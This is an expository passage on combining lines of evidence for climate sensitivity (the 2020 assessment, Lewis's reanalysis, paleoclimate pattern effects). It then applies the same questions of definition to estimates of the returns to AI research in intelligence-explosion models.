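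The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) accepted that all the evidence together gives a stronger constraint than any single line, but still treated the upper 95% limit as uncertain, in part because the lines might depend on each other. Knutti and Hegerl (2008), in *The equilibrium sensitivity of the Earth's temperature to radiation changes*, warned that the lines must be entirely independent unless the calculation allows for dependence. They added that combining evidence shrinks the errors researchers have counted, so the errors they have neglected make up a larger share of the true uncertainty. They nevertheless thought that combining lines might be more promising than searching for one decisive line of observations.

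*Comment on "Using multiple observationally-based constraints to estimate climate sensitivity"* (Henriksson, Arjas and colleagues, 2010) identified overlaps between the lines of evidence in the 2006 calculation. All three lines relied on climate models, and the estimates from the warming trend and from volcanoes both depended on how much heat the oceans absorb. The volcanic estimate also ignored uncertainty in the forcing. Removing the volcanic evidence raised the upper end of the 95% range from 4.9 to 5.6 °C, and slightly widening the ice-age estimate as well raised it to about 6 °C.

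In *Reply to Henriksson et al.'s comment*, Annan and Hargreaves (2011) answered that ignoring relevant data can be expected to exaggerate uncertainty, while wrongly assuming independence can make a range either too narrow or too wide. They added that their critics' own figures supported the original conclusion that a sensitivity above 6 °C was improbable. They were right that leaving evidence out can also distort the range. But knowing that the error from assuming independence could go either way is not very reassuring until someone works out which way it goes, and the 2006 paper had not done that for the models or the oceans.

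Annan, Hargreaves, Knutti and Hegerl all later co-wrote *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (2020). Its introduction cites both papers in explaining that using only some of the evidence makes the range too wide if the rest is consistent with it, but that a combination must allow for any information or assumptions the lines share.

### A diagram of the links

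Sherwood and colleagues kept track of those links with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Circles stand for 15 uncertain quantities: the six feedbacks, their total Λ, the forcing F from doubled carbon dioxide, the sensitivity S, and the forcing and temperature change in each of three past periods. Squares stand for the evidence about them. Arrows run from the six feedbacks to Λ, and from Λ to S and the three temperature changes.

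The arrows determine what can be treated separately. Each circle is independent of everything except its own effects once the quantities with arrows pointing directly to it are known. For example, if Λ, F and the historical forcing are known, then also knowing the individual feedbacks or the ice-age climate can't improve a prediction of the warming since the 19th century. The historical likelihood therefore needs only a few of the 15 variables, and the program can multiply it by the other likelihoods.

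The diagram also shows that all three lines of evidence depend on F, and that the ice-age and Pliocene estimates both depend on the correction for slow equilibration. In each random draw, the program used the same value of F for all three lines and the same correction for both ancient estimates. The remaining errors in the two ancient estimates are largely independent, because scientists reconstruct temperatures and greenhouse gases differently for each period.

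However, leaving out an arrow assumes that there is no direct link, and the network cannot be used to check that assumption. For instance, it has no arrows from the pattern of ocean warming to both the historical correction and the cloud feedbacks. The team had to look for such links by reasoning about the physics.

### Errors that reinforce and errors that cancel

Sherwood and colleagues called a possible shared error "reinforcing" if it would push two lines of evidence in the same direction and "buffered" if it would push them in opposite directions. Ignoring a buffered error makes the final range too wide, if anything, so they focused on reinforcing errors.

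| Possible shared error | Effect on the estimates of S | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Modellers adjusted or selected climate models to match the observed warming | An error in the historical estimate recurs in the process estimate | Reinforcing |
| The recent pattern of ocean warming is partly a lasting response to carbon dioxide | Historical and process estimates are both too high | Reinforcing |
| Clouds respond less to the pattern of ocean warming than models indicate | Historical estimate too high, ancient estimate too low | Buffered |
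| Aerosols and dust both cool the planet less than expected | Historical estimate too high, ice-age estimate too low | Buffered |
| Doubling carbon dioxide causes a larger forcing than expected | Historical estimate too high, ancient estimate too low | Buffered |

The most obvious possible source of dependence was the use of global climate models to interpret every line of evidence. The team argued that each line relies on a different part of the models. Process evidence uses the response of clouds to average warming, while the historical correction uses the effects of regional differences from that average. The two appear to be uncorrelated across sets of models. Ancient-climate estimates use the models mainly to adjust the forcings, for example to account for the atmosphere's response to ice sheets. This is reasonable evidence against a common error, but it comes largely from the models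 themselves, and a fault present in every model would not show up as a correlation.

A more specific worry was that modellers, who know how much the planet has warmed, may have rejected model versions that disagreed with that warming. The process estimate would then already include some of the historical evidence. To guard against this, the team did not rely on global models alone for its feedback estimates, or use the models' own values of climate sensitivity.

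The direction of a shared aerosol error was less certain than it appears in the table, because aerosols affect clouds in complicated ways. The team therefore calculated the two extreme cases, in which modern and ancient aerosol errors completely match or oppose each other, and neither changed the posterior much.

That left the pattern of ocean warming as the one important reinforcing error. Both the historical correction and the estimate for low clouds assume that long-term warming will be fairly even across the tropics, as models predict. If carbon dioxide is partly responsible for the uneven warming so far and the pattern lasts, the historical correction is too large. In that case, the process evidence also omits a feedback that reduces warming, so both lines overestimate S.

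### Putting a number on the overlap

To measure the effect, Sherwood and colleagues used the two bell curves for Λ from the earlier example of multiplying. The historical correction for the pattern had a standard deviation of 0.3 W/m² per degree. They assumed that half of its variance came from uncertainty about the lasting pattern, which gives a shared error of 0.3/√2, or 0.21. They then split each line's total error into shared and unshared parts:

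| Line | Total error | Unshared part | Shared part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Historical | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.21 |

(The squares of the parts add, so 0.39² + 0.21² ≈ 0.44².) These figures imply a correlation of only about 0.18 between the two lines. If the researcher treats the lines as independent, the combined error is 0.34, as before. If the researcher accounts for the shared error, combining the lines reduces only the unshared parts, to 0.31, and adding back the shared part, again as squares, gives 0.37. The 90% range for S from these two lines alone then widens from 2.2–6.9 °C to 2.1–7.4 °C.

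The overlap has little effect because the shared variance is about a sixth of the unshared historical variance and less than a third of the unshared process variance. It would matter more if researchers greatly reduced the other errors, as Knutti and Hegerl had warned. The result also depends on the assumption that half the variance in the correction is shared. If all of it were shared, the same arithmetic would give a combined error of 0.40. The test also treats the shared error as equally likely to raise or lower S, although the scenario behind it would only lower S.

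### Changing the assumptions

The team also reran the full calculation with different evidence and assumptions.

| Calculation | Median S | 66% range | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | **3.1 °C** | **2.6–3.9 °C** | **2.3–4.7 °C** |
| Without historical evidence* | 2.9 °C | 2.3–3.7 °C | 2.0–4.6 °C |
| Without Pliocene evidence* | 3.1 °C | 2.5–4.0 °C | 2.2–5.1 °C |
| Without ice-age evidence* | 3.2 °C | 2.6–4.1 °C | 2.3–5.1 °C |
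| Prior that treats all values of S as equally likely* | 3.5 °C | 2.8–4.5 °C | 2.4–5.7 °C |
| Fatter tails | 3.1 °C | 2.5–4.0 °C | 2.2–4.9 °C |
| Without process evidence | 3.1 °C | 2.4–4.1 °C | 2.0–5.2 °C |
| Without any ancient evidence | 3.3 °C | 2.6–4.6 °C | 2.2–6.4 °C |
| Without process evidence, and with the equal-S prior | 3.7 °C | 2.8–5.2 °C | 2.3–6.9 °C |

The asterisks mark the tests the team used to set its outer bounds, which were 2.3 to 4.5 °C for the 66% range and 2.0 to 5.7 °C for the 5–95% range. The last two rows exceed those bounds. The team thought dismissing all the process evidence was too extreme to be plausible, because it would mean discarding much of the known physics of climate.

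Among the marked tests, removing the historical record lowered the bottom of the range most, and changing the prior raised the top most. The Baseline prior spreads probability evenly over each feedback, and therefore over Λ. With F at 4.0 W/m², S values from 2 to 3 °C cover a stretch of Λ 15 times as wide as values from 9 to 10 °C, so the Baseline starts out giving high sensitivities little probability. Some researchers consider this unfair. The alternative prior spreads probability evenly over S from near zero to 20 °C.

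The alternative prior, though apparently neutral, assumes that the feedbacks offset one another, because high sensitivities require them to nearly cancel. The correlation between any one feedback and the sum of the other five is −0.83. A better measurement of sea ice would therefore change a researcher's beliefs about clouds, even if nobody had learned anything new about clouds. Sherwood and colleagues found no physical reason for the correlation but kept the test using this prior as a limit on what others might reasonably assume. The choice of prior matters more when there is less evidence. Switching priors raises the 95th percentile from 4.7 to 5.7 °C when all the evidence is included, and from 5.2 to 6.9 °C without the process line.

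The test with fatter tails allows for unexpectedly large errors within each line of evidence. A bell curve gives very large errors almost no probability, which may be overconfident when the error is estimated from a small sample, such as the six model experiments used for the pattern correction. The team replaced many of the bell curves with Student's t distributions, which make extreme values more likely. This increased the standard deviation of the pattern correction from 0.3 to 0.39. The final range hardly changed, because an extreme value in one line still had to be consistent with the other two. However, the calculation assumed that large errors in different lines were unrelated.

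Removing a whole line of evidence partly fills that gap. If two lines shared all their errors, one of them would add almost nothing, so dropping it gives a generous upper limit on the effect of their dependence. This doesn't limit the effect of an error shared by all three lines, because the remaining two would still contain it. Sherwood and colleagues could address that possibility only by argument. They thought an unexpected cloud feedback was the only physical surprise large enough to matter, and that it should have left signs in the historical or ancient record unless a second, unrelated surprise had hidden them.

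### Evidence left out of the Baseline

The team left out some evidence because it could not estimate the overlap well enough. It omitted a burst of warming about 56 million years ago, which supported the Pliocene estimate, because it had no firm basis for treating the errors in the two periods as independent. Satellite records of year-to-year changes in Earth's energy balance gave values of Λ between about −1.13 and −1.25, close to the process estimate of −1.30. Including them would have narrowed the process range, but allowing for feedbacks the team had missed would have widened it. The team could not quantify either effect precisely, so it left the range unchanged.

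The emergent constraints described earlier were the largest omission. The team examined 17, and their central estimates of S all fell between 2.8 and 4.2 °C. The corresponding values of Λ averaged −1.01, with a standard deviation of 0.14. If their errors were independent, the error of that average would be about 0.03. The team judged it to be 0.6, almost 18 times as large.

The team was cautious partly because all the emergent constraints depend on global climate models. Researchers may also have chosen the observable quantities because they happened to correlate well with sensitivity in the models available. When an earlier study tested five constraints from older models on a newer set, four had no predictive skill. Some constraints also use the same observations of tropical low clouds as the process evidence. The team concluded that the two kinds of evidence were not wholly dependent, but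 probably not wholly independent either, so it added the emergent constraints only as a test. With an error of 0.6, they moved the 66% range up by 0.1 °C, to 2.7–4.0 °C, without narrowing it.

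## Has the narrower climate range held up?

Nicholas Lewis, an independent researcher in Bath, England, reworked the Baseline calculation in 2022 and got a much lower estimate of climate sensitivity (S). His median was 2.16 °C, with a 66% range of 1.75 to 2.7 °C and a 5–95% range of 1.55 to 3.2 °C. His 66% range overlaps the Baseline's range of 2.6 to 3.9 °C by only 0.1 °C. Lewis puts the chance that S is below 2.3 °C at more than 50%, compared with 5% in the Baseline.

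### Method and inputs

Lewis changed both the statistics and the inputs, but kept the same three lines of evidence and almost the same equations. One statistical change was to replace the Baseline's prior with a Jeffreys prior, which is calculated from the statistical model. It gives more weight to values of S at which the data would distinguish sharply between neighbouring values. It is meant to improve calibration, so that over many uses of the method, a 5–95% range should contain the true value about 90% of the time.

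Lewis also recalculated the likelihoods. He argued that the team's way of averaging over random draws made the historical record look less compatible with high sensitivities than it is. The other methods he used agreed closely with each other.

Lewis (2025), in *Comment on “Opinion: Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?”*, shows how the estimate moved as he made each change in turn.

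| Cumulative change | Median S | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 Baseline | 3.1 °C | 2.3–4.7 °C |
| New prior and likelihoods | 3.23 °C | 2.3–5.05 °C |
| Forcing from CO2, and the conversion from final warming to S | 2.82 °C | 1.95–4.35 °C |
| IPCC's 2021 values for historical warming and forcings other than aerosols | 2.64 °C | 1.85–4.1 °C |
| Less ice-age cooling, larger ice-age forcing | 2.51 °C | 1.7–3.9 °C |
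| Newer model results for the Pliocene | 2.36 °C | 1.65–3.65 °C |
| Slightly stronger heat loss from a warmer planet | 2.34 °C | 1.65–3.6 °C |
| Weaker cloud feedback | 2.19 °C | 1.55–3.3 °C |
| Smaller historical pattern effect | 2.15 °C | 1.55–3.25 °C |
| Weaker aerosol cooling | 2.16 °C | 1.55–3.2 °C |

The new statistics raised the median by about 0.1 °C, and the new inputs lowered it by 1.07 °C. The inputs also account for all of the apparent gain in precision. Lewis's 5–95% range is narrower in degrees than the Baseline's, but the top of each range is a little over twice the bottom. Because S is the forcing divided by the strength of the feedbacks, the same relative uncertainty covers fewer degrees when S is lower.

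The first revision of the inputs is the largest and mainly concerns arithmetic. In almost all climate models, feedbacks damp the warming less as the decades pass, so the 150 years of simulated warming that define S follow a curve. The straight line used to calculate S therefore starts too low and implies a smaller forcing than CO2 actually causes. The estimate of S from this line is its starting value divided by its slope. Lewis says the team instead divided the true forcing by the slope, which made S about 16% too high in the process and historical lines of evidence. He therefore multiplied the forcing by 0.86, the typical ratio of the line's starting value to the true forcing in 26 climate models.

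For the process evidence, the team divided a forcing of 4.0 W/m² by 1.30 to get 3.1 °C. Lewis started from the IPCC's newer forcing of 3.93 W/m², which the correction reduces to 3.38. Dividing that by the team's 1.30 gives 2.6 °C. His weaker cloud feedback (+0.27 instead of +0.45) and slightly stronger heat loss change Λ to −1.53, which lowers S to 2.2 °C.

In the public review of Lewis's comment, Steven Sherwood objected to the 0.86. He wrote that the team had effectively inferred both the forcing and the feedbacks from equilibrium responses, so correcting only the forcing makes them inconsistent. As a check, he noted that the team's process estimate matches the median sensitivity of climate models, which he would expect because its forcing and feedbacks are close to theirs. In his *Final response to the Editor* (2025), Lewis quotes the 2020 assessment's definition of S, which uses the straight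 line, and its statement that it estimates feedbacks over the first 150 years. On that definition Lewis's arithmetic looks right, although the size of the correction comes entirely from climate models.

### Replies to the reanalysis

Rejecting a large pattern effect and assuming weaker aerosol cooling lowered Lewis's median by 0.03 °C and the top of the range by 0.1 °C (last two rows of the table). Lewis's estimate from the historical record alone still ran from 1.2 to 7.6 °C, and its likelihood is too flat to have much influence once the other lines have narrowed the range. *Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?* (Sherwood and Forest, 2024) had dismissed the reanalysis as a selective use of evidence. Sherwood and Forest thought the two revisions let Lewis use the historical record to rule out high sensitivities and so produced most of the reduction in the range, which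 the table contradicts.

Sherwood conceded in the public review that he and Forest might have been wrong about this, and asked for the step-by-step breakdown that Lewis then added. After Lewis recalculated the likelihoods, using the Jeffreys prior widened the range from 2.25–4.85 °C to 2.3–5.05 °C, although Sherwood had written that this prior was the main reason for the narrower range.

Later work supports some of Lewis's revisions. In *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity*, Marvel and Webb (2025), who both worked on the 2020 assessment, acknowledge that its correction for the pattern effect may be too high and its uncertainty understated. The correction, 0.5 W/m² per degree, relied on the ocean temperature dataset that gives the largest values. Lewis used 0.35, and a 2023 study that averaged seven datasets found 0.30.

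Sherwood's remaining objection is harder to answer. He says Lewis adopted the IPCC's newer values where they lowered climate sensitivity but not where they would have raised it. For example, Lewis weakened the feedback from low clouds but left the estimate for high clouds unchanged, although recent studies no longer find that high clouds reduce warming. Lewis replies that each revision should be judged by whether it improved its input, not by which way it moved the result. But seven of his eight input revisions lower the median, and the eighth leaves it almost unchanged. If the original errors fell in both directions, an even-handed search should have found some revisions that raise it. Even if each revision is defensible, the choice of which inputs to re-examine can bias the combined result.

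The 2020 team's tests could not have shown how far such choices might move the result. Removing any one of the three lines of evidence changed the median by at most 0.2 °C. Lewis kept all three lines but changed the median by five times as much, by making many modest revisions in the same direction.

### Overconfidence in later studies

Sherwood and Forest concluded that the 2020 and 2021 ranges were still approximately right. Several later studies claimed to narrow them, but Sherwood and Forest judged every one that calculated probabilities to be overconfident. These studies accounted for errors in their data but left out structural uncertainty, which is doubt about the assumptions that connect the data to climate sensitivity.

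One example is the 2021 study that Lewis used for the low-cloud feedback. It assumes that clouds' response to global warming can be inferred from how they vary between regions today, and that errors for different cloud types are independent. Sherwood and Forest call these assumptions optimistic and untested, though Lewis did widen the study's uncertainty to match the team's. When several approaches are plausible and none can be ruled out, Sherwood and Forest recommend averaging the results, because choosing one gives a range that is too narrow.

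They saw no agreement among credible studies on whether the central estimate should rise or fall. Some work suggested that mid-level clouds and clouds over the Southern Ocean add more warming than the team had assumed. One study of aerosols found stronger cooling, which implies a slightly higher sensitivity, but it considered only sulfate particles and shallow clouds. Research on the late Miocene, a warm period before the Pliocene, also pointed to higher sensitivity, though its reliability was still uncertain.

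More precise data do not always help. Sherwood and Forest note that satellites, ocean measurements and models already agree reasonably well on Earth's energy imbalance. In the historical calculation, the change in the imbalance has a standard deviation of 0.18 W/m², while the 90% range for the forcing is about 2.7 W/m² wide. If both errors followed bell curves, perfect knowledge of the imbalance would reduce their combined error by only about 2%. They expect more from research on cloud processes and on the temperatures and forcings of ancient climates.

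### New evidence from ancient climates

The ice-age evidence has since changed substantially. The 2020 team added 0.25 W/m² per degree to the ice-age value of Λ to make it comparable with today's. *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates* finds that this correction should have the opposite sign. Ice sheets intensified the cooling of the North Pacific and North Atlantic, where colder water produces more low clouds, which reflect sunlight and cause further cooling. Doubling carbon dioxide today would not produce this pattern, so the ice-age climate was more sensitive to its forcing than the modern climate is to CO2.

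The researchers measured the difference by running atmospheric models with reconstructed ice-age ocean temperatures and comparing the feedbacks with those under doubled CO2. The correction was negative in all five models and with all four reconstructions, and averaged −0.40 W/m² per degree. The team had given its correction of +0.25 a standard deviation of about 0.25, so the new value is 2.6 standard deviations below that. The assessment had mentioned that ice-age patterns might matter but did not adjust for them, because nobody had measured their effect.

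The revised ice-age evidence alone gives a median of 2.4 °C and a 5–95% range of 1.4 to 5.0 °C. Combining it with the other lines of evidence lowers the overall median by only 0.2 °C, to 2.9 °C.

*Paleoclimate pattern effects help constrain climate sensitivity and 21st-century warming* (Cooper, Armour, Hakim and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to the Pliocene. Recent reconstructions make that period about 1 °C warmer than previously thought, and the ice age colder. Both changes imply a higher climate sensitivity. But Pliocene ice sheets, mountains and vegetation also produced ocean temperature patterns that amplified the temperature change, and correcting for this lowers the estimate again.

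| Estimate | Evidence changed | Median | 66% range | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 Baseline | – | 3.1 °C | 2.6–3.9 °C | 2.3–4.7 °C |
| Lewis, 2022 reanalysis | All three lines | 2.2 °C | 1.75–2.7 °C | 1.55–3.2 °C |
| *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates* | Ice age | 2.9 °C | 2.4–3.5 °C | 2.1–4.1 °C |
| Cooper and colleagues | Ice age and Pliocene | 2.8 °C | 2.4–3.4 °C | 2.1–4.0 °C |

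### When lines of evidence disagree

Marvel and Webb describe a weakness in multiplying likelihoods that they call the "Twin Peaks" problem. With the 2020 inputs, the historical likelihood peaks at a Λ of about −1.0. The ice-age likelihood peaks at −1.7 if feedbacks are the same in cold and warm climates. The product of two bell curves has the same width however far apart their centres are, and the product of likelihoods with other shapes can get even narrower as their overlap shrinks. The combined estimate can therefore look precise even when the peaks differ because the two lines of evidence are measuring different things.

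They address this by comparing interpretations as well as values of Λ. With the team's ice-age data, the evidence is 1.33 times as probable if feedbacks depend on temperature as if they do not. With a reconstruction in which the ice age was 6.1 °C colder than the pre-industrial climate, instead of 5 °C, the ratio is 0.93. Both ratios are close to 1, so the choice of interpretation still depends mostly on prior judgment. The choice of data matters more. Under the simpler interpretation, the team's data give a 5–95% range of 1.2 to 3.7 °C for S, and the colder reconstruction gives 2.6 to 4.7 °C.

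Published estimates of ice-age cooling conflict. Those that Marvel and Webb cite include work by James Hansen and colleagues, who argue for a higher climate sensitivity. Pooling the estimates gives a 90% range of 4.5 to 4.8 °C if every study measures the same cooling and reports all of its error. Marvel and Webb instead recommend a random-effects analysis, which assumes that each study also has an unreported error of its own and infers the typical size of these errors from how much the studies disagree. This gives a range of 4.8 to 5.9 °C, which is almost four times as wide and meets the first range only at 4.8 °C.

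For future assessments, Marvel and Webb propose that the organisers choose the interpretations in advance and weight each one by how well it predicts the evidence. Experts would then state their priors for each uncertain quantity. They would start with equal weight, but an expert who was certain that Λ was near −3 would lose almost all influence, because that belief makes the evidence very improbable. This would make disagreements visible, but the averaging can cover only interpretations that somebody has listed. Neither of the two interpretations that Marvel and Webb compare for the ice age includes the effect of ice sheets on ocean patterns, though they note that a fuller version could.

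### Better evidence or better arithmetic?

The 2020 figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the narrowing came from combining the lines of evidence. Process evidence alone gives a range of about 2.3 to 4.7 °C at one standard deviation either side, compared with the IPCC's earlier 1.5 to 4.5 °C. Better knowledge of feedbacks, especially from clouds, can therefore account for 0.8 °C of the 1.1 °C rise in the lower end. It can't account for the drop in the upper end to 3.9 °C, which came only when the team combined process evidence with the other lines.

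The 2006 calculation by Annan and Hargreaves also suggests that the upper limit came mainly from combining lines of evidence. With much weaker evidence, they estimated a less than 5% chance that sensitivity exceeds 4.5 °C, compared with 7% in the Baseline. Later research did not lower the limit but gave it a firmer basis, because the 2006 result had relied on untested assumptions about how much the lines of evidence overlapped.

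The upper limit has also held up better since 2020. All three recalculations in the table put the 95th percentile below the Baseline's 4.7 °C. The lower limit has moved down in all three, and whether S could plausibly be below 2 °C now depends largely on which of Lewis's inputs a reader accepts.

Combining the lines of evidence protected the result well against a mistake in one of them. Reversing the ice-age correction changed the ice-age estimate of Λ by 0.65 W/m² per degree, half the size of the process estimate, but moved the overall median by only 0.2 °C. Combining gave much less protection against a mistake in converting the evidence to a common quantity. Lewis's first revision, to the CO2 forcing and the definition of S, lowered the estimates from all three lines and moved the median by 0.4 °C. If he is right, the mistake he corrected was a reinforcing error. Lewis says the team knew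 about the mismatch in the forcing but wrongly thought it affected only feedbacks estimated from climate models.

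## Which quantity should estimates for AI research share?

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists published estimates of the returns to AI research alongside its own. The central values range from 0.83 to 1.89, but several of the estimates measure different quantities. Forethought's 1.2 is for research in which only labour grows, while Ho and Whitfill's 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models are for research in which labour and computing power grow together. Ho and Whitfill's figures also concern the efficiency of training AI systems, whereas Tadepalli's 1.07 mainly concerns the efficiency of running them.

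Climate scientists had to agree on one definition of climate sensitivity before they could combine their evidence. A definition of the returns to AI research has to specify what counts as input, what counts as output, and at what stage of automation the returns apply.

### Labour alone, or labour and computing power?

AI research needs labour, from people or AI systems, and experimental compute, the computing power for testing ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, include both in the research model. They keep experimental compute separate from the computing power that trains the final system and from the computing power that runs AI researchers. In the simplest version, which economists call Cobb–Douglas, research effort is

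E = K^(1−w) L^w

where K is experimental compute, L is labour and w is labour's share of research input. Doubling both inputs doubles effort, but doubling labour alone multiplies it by only 2^w. In a competitive market, w also equals the fraction of the research budget that goes to labour.

After full automation, labour grows in proportion to software quality (L = kA), while the stock of chips changes little over a few months. With K constant, the growth rate of software is proportional to

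A^(−β) × (A^w)^λ = A^(wλ−β)

Progress therefore speeds up only if wλ is larger than β, that is, if w × r exceeds 1. The fixed-compute returns, w × r, are the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research labour doubles and experimental compute stays constant. For example, if r is 1.6 and labour's share is 50%, the fixed-compute returns are 0.8, and progress slows down even though r is well above 1.

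In the Cobb–Douglas case, labour's share stays the same however many AI researchers there are. Otherwise, how the share changes depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which laboratories raise the ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. The table continues the example, with r still at 1.6 and a starting share of 50%. Its last column gives the conditions Whitfill and Wu derive for explosive growth in the long run.

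| Elasticity of substitution | Labour's share after AI labour grows tenfold | Fixed-compute returns at that point | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (easy to substitute) | 76% | 1.2 | r > 1 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 50% | 0.8 | w × r > 1 |
| 0.5 (hard to substitute) | 9% | 0.15 | β < 0 |

A negative β would mean that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think this is implausible, because even a fixed number of human researchers would then produce explosive growth. The fixed-compute returns start at 0.8 in all three rows and diverge only as AI labour grows, so anyone giving an estimate has to specify the point in time it applies to.

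Researchers do not always agree on which input an estimate measures. In their main text, Ho and Whitfill describe their paper counts as a proxy for the number of researchers. In their technical appendix, the same counts represent labour and computing power together, so they multiply the resulting r by labour's share to allow for limited compute. Chan and colleagues use these estimates as returns to labour alone. They note that r is lower on this definition than if all inputs grew, but they do not reduce the figures they take from Ho and Whitfill.

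Treating the papers as a measure of labour does not remove the need for a correction. Experimental compute grew over the same years and produced part of the progress. Under steady growth, with g_L and g_K as the growth rates of labour and compute, software grows at the rate

g_A = r × (w g_L + (1 − w) g_K)

Suppose again that r is 1.6 and w is 50%, and that compute grew twice as fast as labour. Software then grew 1.6 × 1.5 = 2.4 times as fast as labour. Dividing software growth by labour growth alone would give returns of 2.4, three times the fixed-compute returns of 0.8. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that rapid growth in computing power probably biases existing estimates upwards. Tadepalli's estimate has the same problem, because he divides efficiency growth by staff growth at AI companies and leaves experimental compute out of his model.

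The difference between the two inputs is also large outside AI. *The Role of R&D Factors in Economic Growth*, a 2024 US Census Bureau working paper, attributes at least 77% of the growth in ideas since the early 1960s to inputs other than labour, which grew much faster than the research workforce. Economists often measure research input by spending, which covers equipment as well as salaries, so their results are returns to total input. Multiplying these by labour's share gives the fixed-compute returns.

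The input also has to cover everyone whose work contributed to the output. Developers borrow ideas from each other and from universities. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows that such exchanges can sustain acceleration across a field even when no organisation could do so alone. If two identical laboratories each have returns of 0.6 from their own improvements and 0.6 from the other laboratory's, their joint returns are 1.2. Counting only one company's staff and chips means attributing to them progress that outsiders helped to make. If outside research grew more slowly than the company did, as Ho and Whitfill think likely, leaving it out makes the estimated returns too low.

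### Training efficiency, running efficiency or capability?

Running efficiency is how little computing power a finished AI system needs to do a given task. Doubling it doubles the number of automated AI researchers that the same chips can run.

Training efficiency has a less direct effect. If it doubles, a developer with the same training compute gets a more capable system, but not necessarily one that takes less compute to run. Converting this gain into labour requires a judgement about how many of the old AI researchers one new one equals. If each doubling of training efficiency is equivalent to m doublings of the number of researchers, labour grows as A^m and the fixed-compute returns become m × w × r.

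Chan and colleagues set m to 1 but say it might be higher, because even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. m could also be well below 1 if each doubling of training efficiency makes a system only slightly better at research. METR considers the effect of capability gains on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the feedback loop.

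Most published estimates of r for AI use training efficiency, and according to Chan and colleagues, nobody knows whether running efficiency has similar returns. Tadepalli tries to measure running efficiency directly. His main source is an estimate of how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed score on a graduate-level science test is shrinking, based on the falling prices of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That source alone would give returns of about 1.36. But it covers few models and a short period, so he pools it with three estimates of training efficiency, which lowers the result to 1.07. The pooled figure is more stable but no longer measures running efficiency alone.

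Measuring capability directly would avoid the conversion from training efficiency, but capability has no natural unit. Ord's example is chess programs, which researchers usually compare by Elo rating. The rating is the logarithm of a measure of playing strength, so the same progress can be linear in Elo and exponential in strength, and estimated returns would depend on the choice of scale. Running efficiency has an obvious unit, the number of equally able researchers that a given set of chips can run. Ord objects that a model of running efficiency describes a "labour explosion" and not an intelligence explosion. He regards such a model as something of a lower bound, because developers can also use AI research to make their systems more intelligent.

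#### A model with both efficiency and capability

Tadepalli starts from the standard model's odd implication that enough first-year computer science students could outperform any leading AI researcher. In his own model, research consists of many tasks, and AI systems can do only some of them. Capability is the share of tasks they can do, and efficiency is how much work they do on those tasks per unit of computing power. If an AI system starts writing better code with the same computing power, this counts as higher efficiency because it could already write code.

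The tasks are complements, so extra work on some cannot fully make up for too little work on others. Suppose AI systems can do 90% of the tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Even unlimited AI labour could then raise research output to at most 100 times what the human researchers would produce alone. If AI systems learn to do half of the remaining tasks, this limit rises to 400 times.

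The model therefore has two kinds of returns. Efficiency returns are the number of times the supply of AI labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Capability returns are the number of times the ceiling doubles. If each doubling of software quality doubles running efficiency m times and halves the human share of tasks h times, then

efficiency returns = m × r

capability returns = h × r / (1 − s)

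where s is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Progress keeps accelerating only if both returns exceed 1. If only efficiency improves fast enough, the tasks that still need people increasingly hold research back. If only capability does, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks without supplying any more labour.

Once AI systems can do every task, the ceiling disappears and only efficiency returns matter. Capability returns still affect whether and when that point arrives. In Tadepalli's model, AI systems never do every task, but progress can still accelerate if the human share shrinks quickly enough. A definition that applies only after full automation would exclude this earlier acceleration. But efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of his simulations, so they are more likely to determine the outcome.

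### Limits to parallel research

Existing estimates of r describe human research communities that grew over years. Full automation could increase a developer's research workforce from thousands to the equivalent of millions, and the returns may not be the same at that scale.

The parameter most likely to change is λ, which measures how much simultaneous effort speeds up discovery. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that λ is hard to separate in economic data from β, which measures diminishing returns to technology. Under steady growth, the data determine only the ratio λ/β, so a λ of 0.5 with a β of 0.4 fits the same growth rates as a λ of 1 with a β of 0.8. This causes few problems while the workforce grows at its usual pace, but researchers can't tell from the ratio alone how a sudden increase would affect progress. If AI researchers start with the tasks that are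 easiest to divide, further increases in effort will go to tasks that are harder to divide, and λ will fall.

In the standard model, doubling the workforce speeds up progress by the same factor whether there are a hundred researchers or billions. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible and gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes with today's tools, because they have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times over.

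AI research has similar limits. Many steps in a training run have to wait for earlier steps, so more chips allow more runs at once but do not necessarily make each run faster. Large numbers of AI researchers also have to avoid duplicating work, learn from each other's results and combine their findings. Trammell calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology", and cites Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents as an example. In his model, the scarcer of research inputs and parallelization technology limits progress.

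If parallelization technology improves at least as quickly as research inputs grow, the standard result holds. If it improves more slowly than inputs grow but faster than the technology researchers are developing, progress still accelerates, but less sharply. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely. A historical r above 1 is therefore no longer enough to establish lasting acceleration, though an r below 1 still counts against it.

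Automation could also make research easier to divide. AI agents can start with identical knowledge and exchange code and experimental records without years of training. Trammell thinks this could produce a large one-time improvement in coordination, which might offset some or all of the fall in λ. He suggests measuring the limits by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. This would help separate the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

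### The time between rounds of improvement

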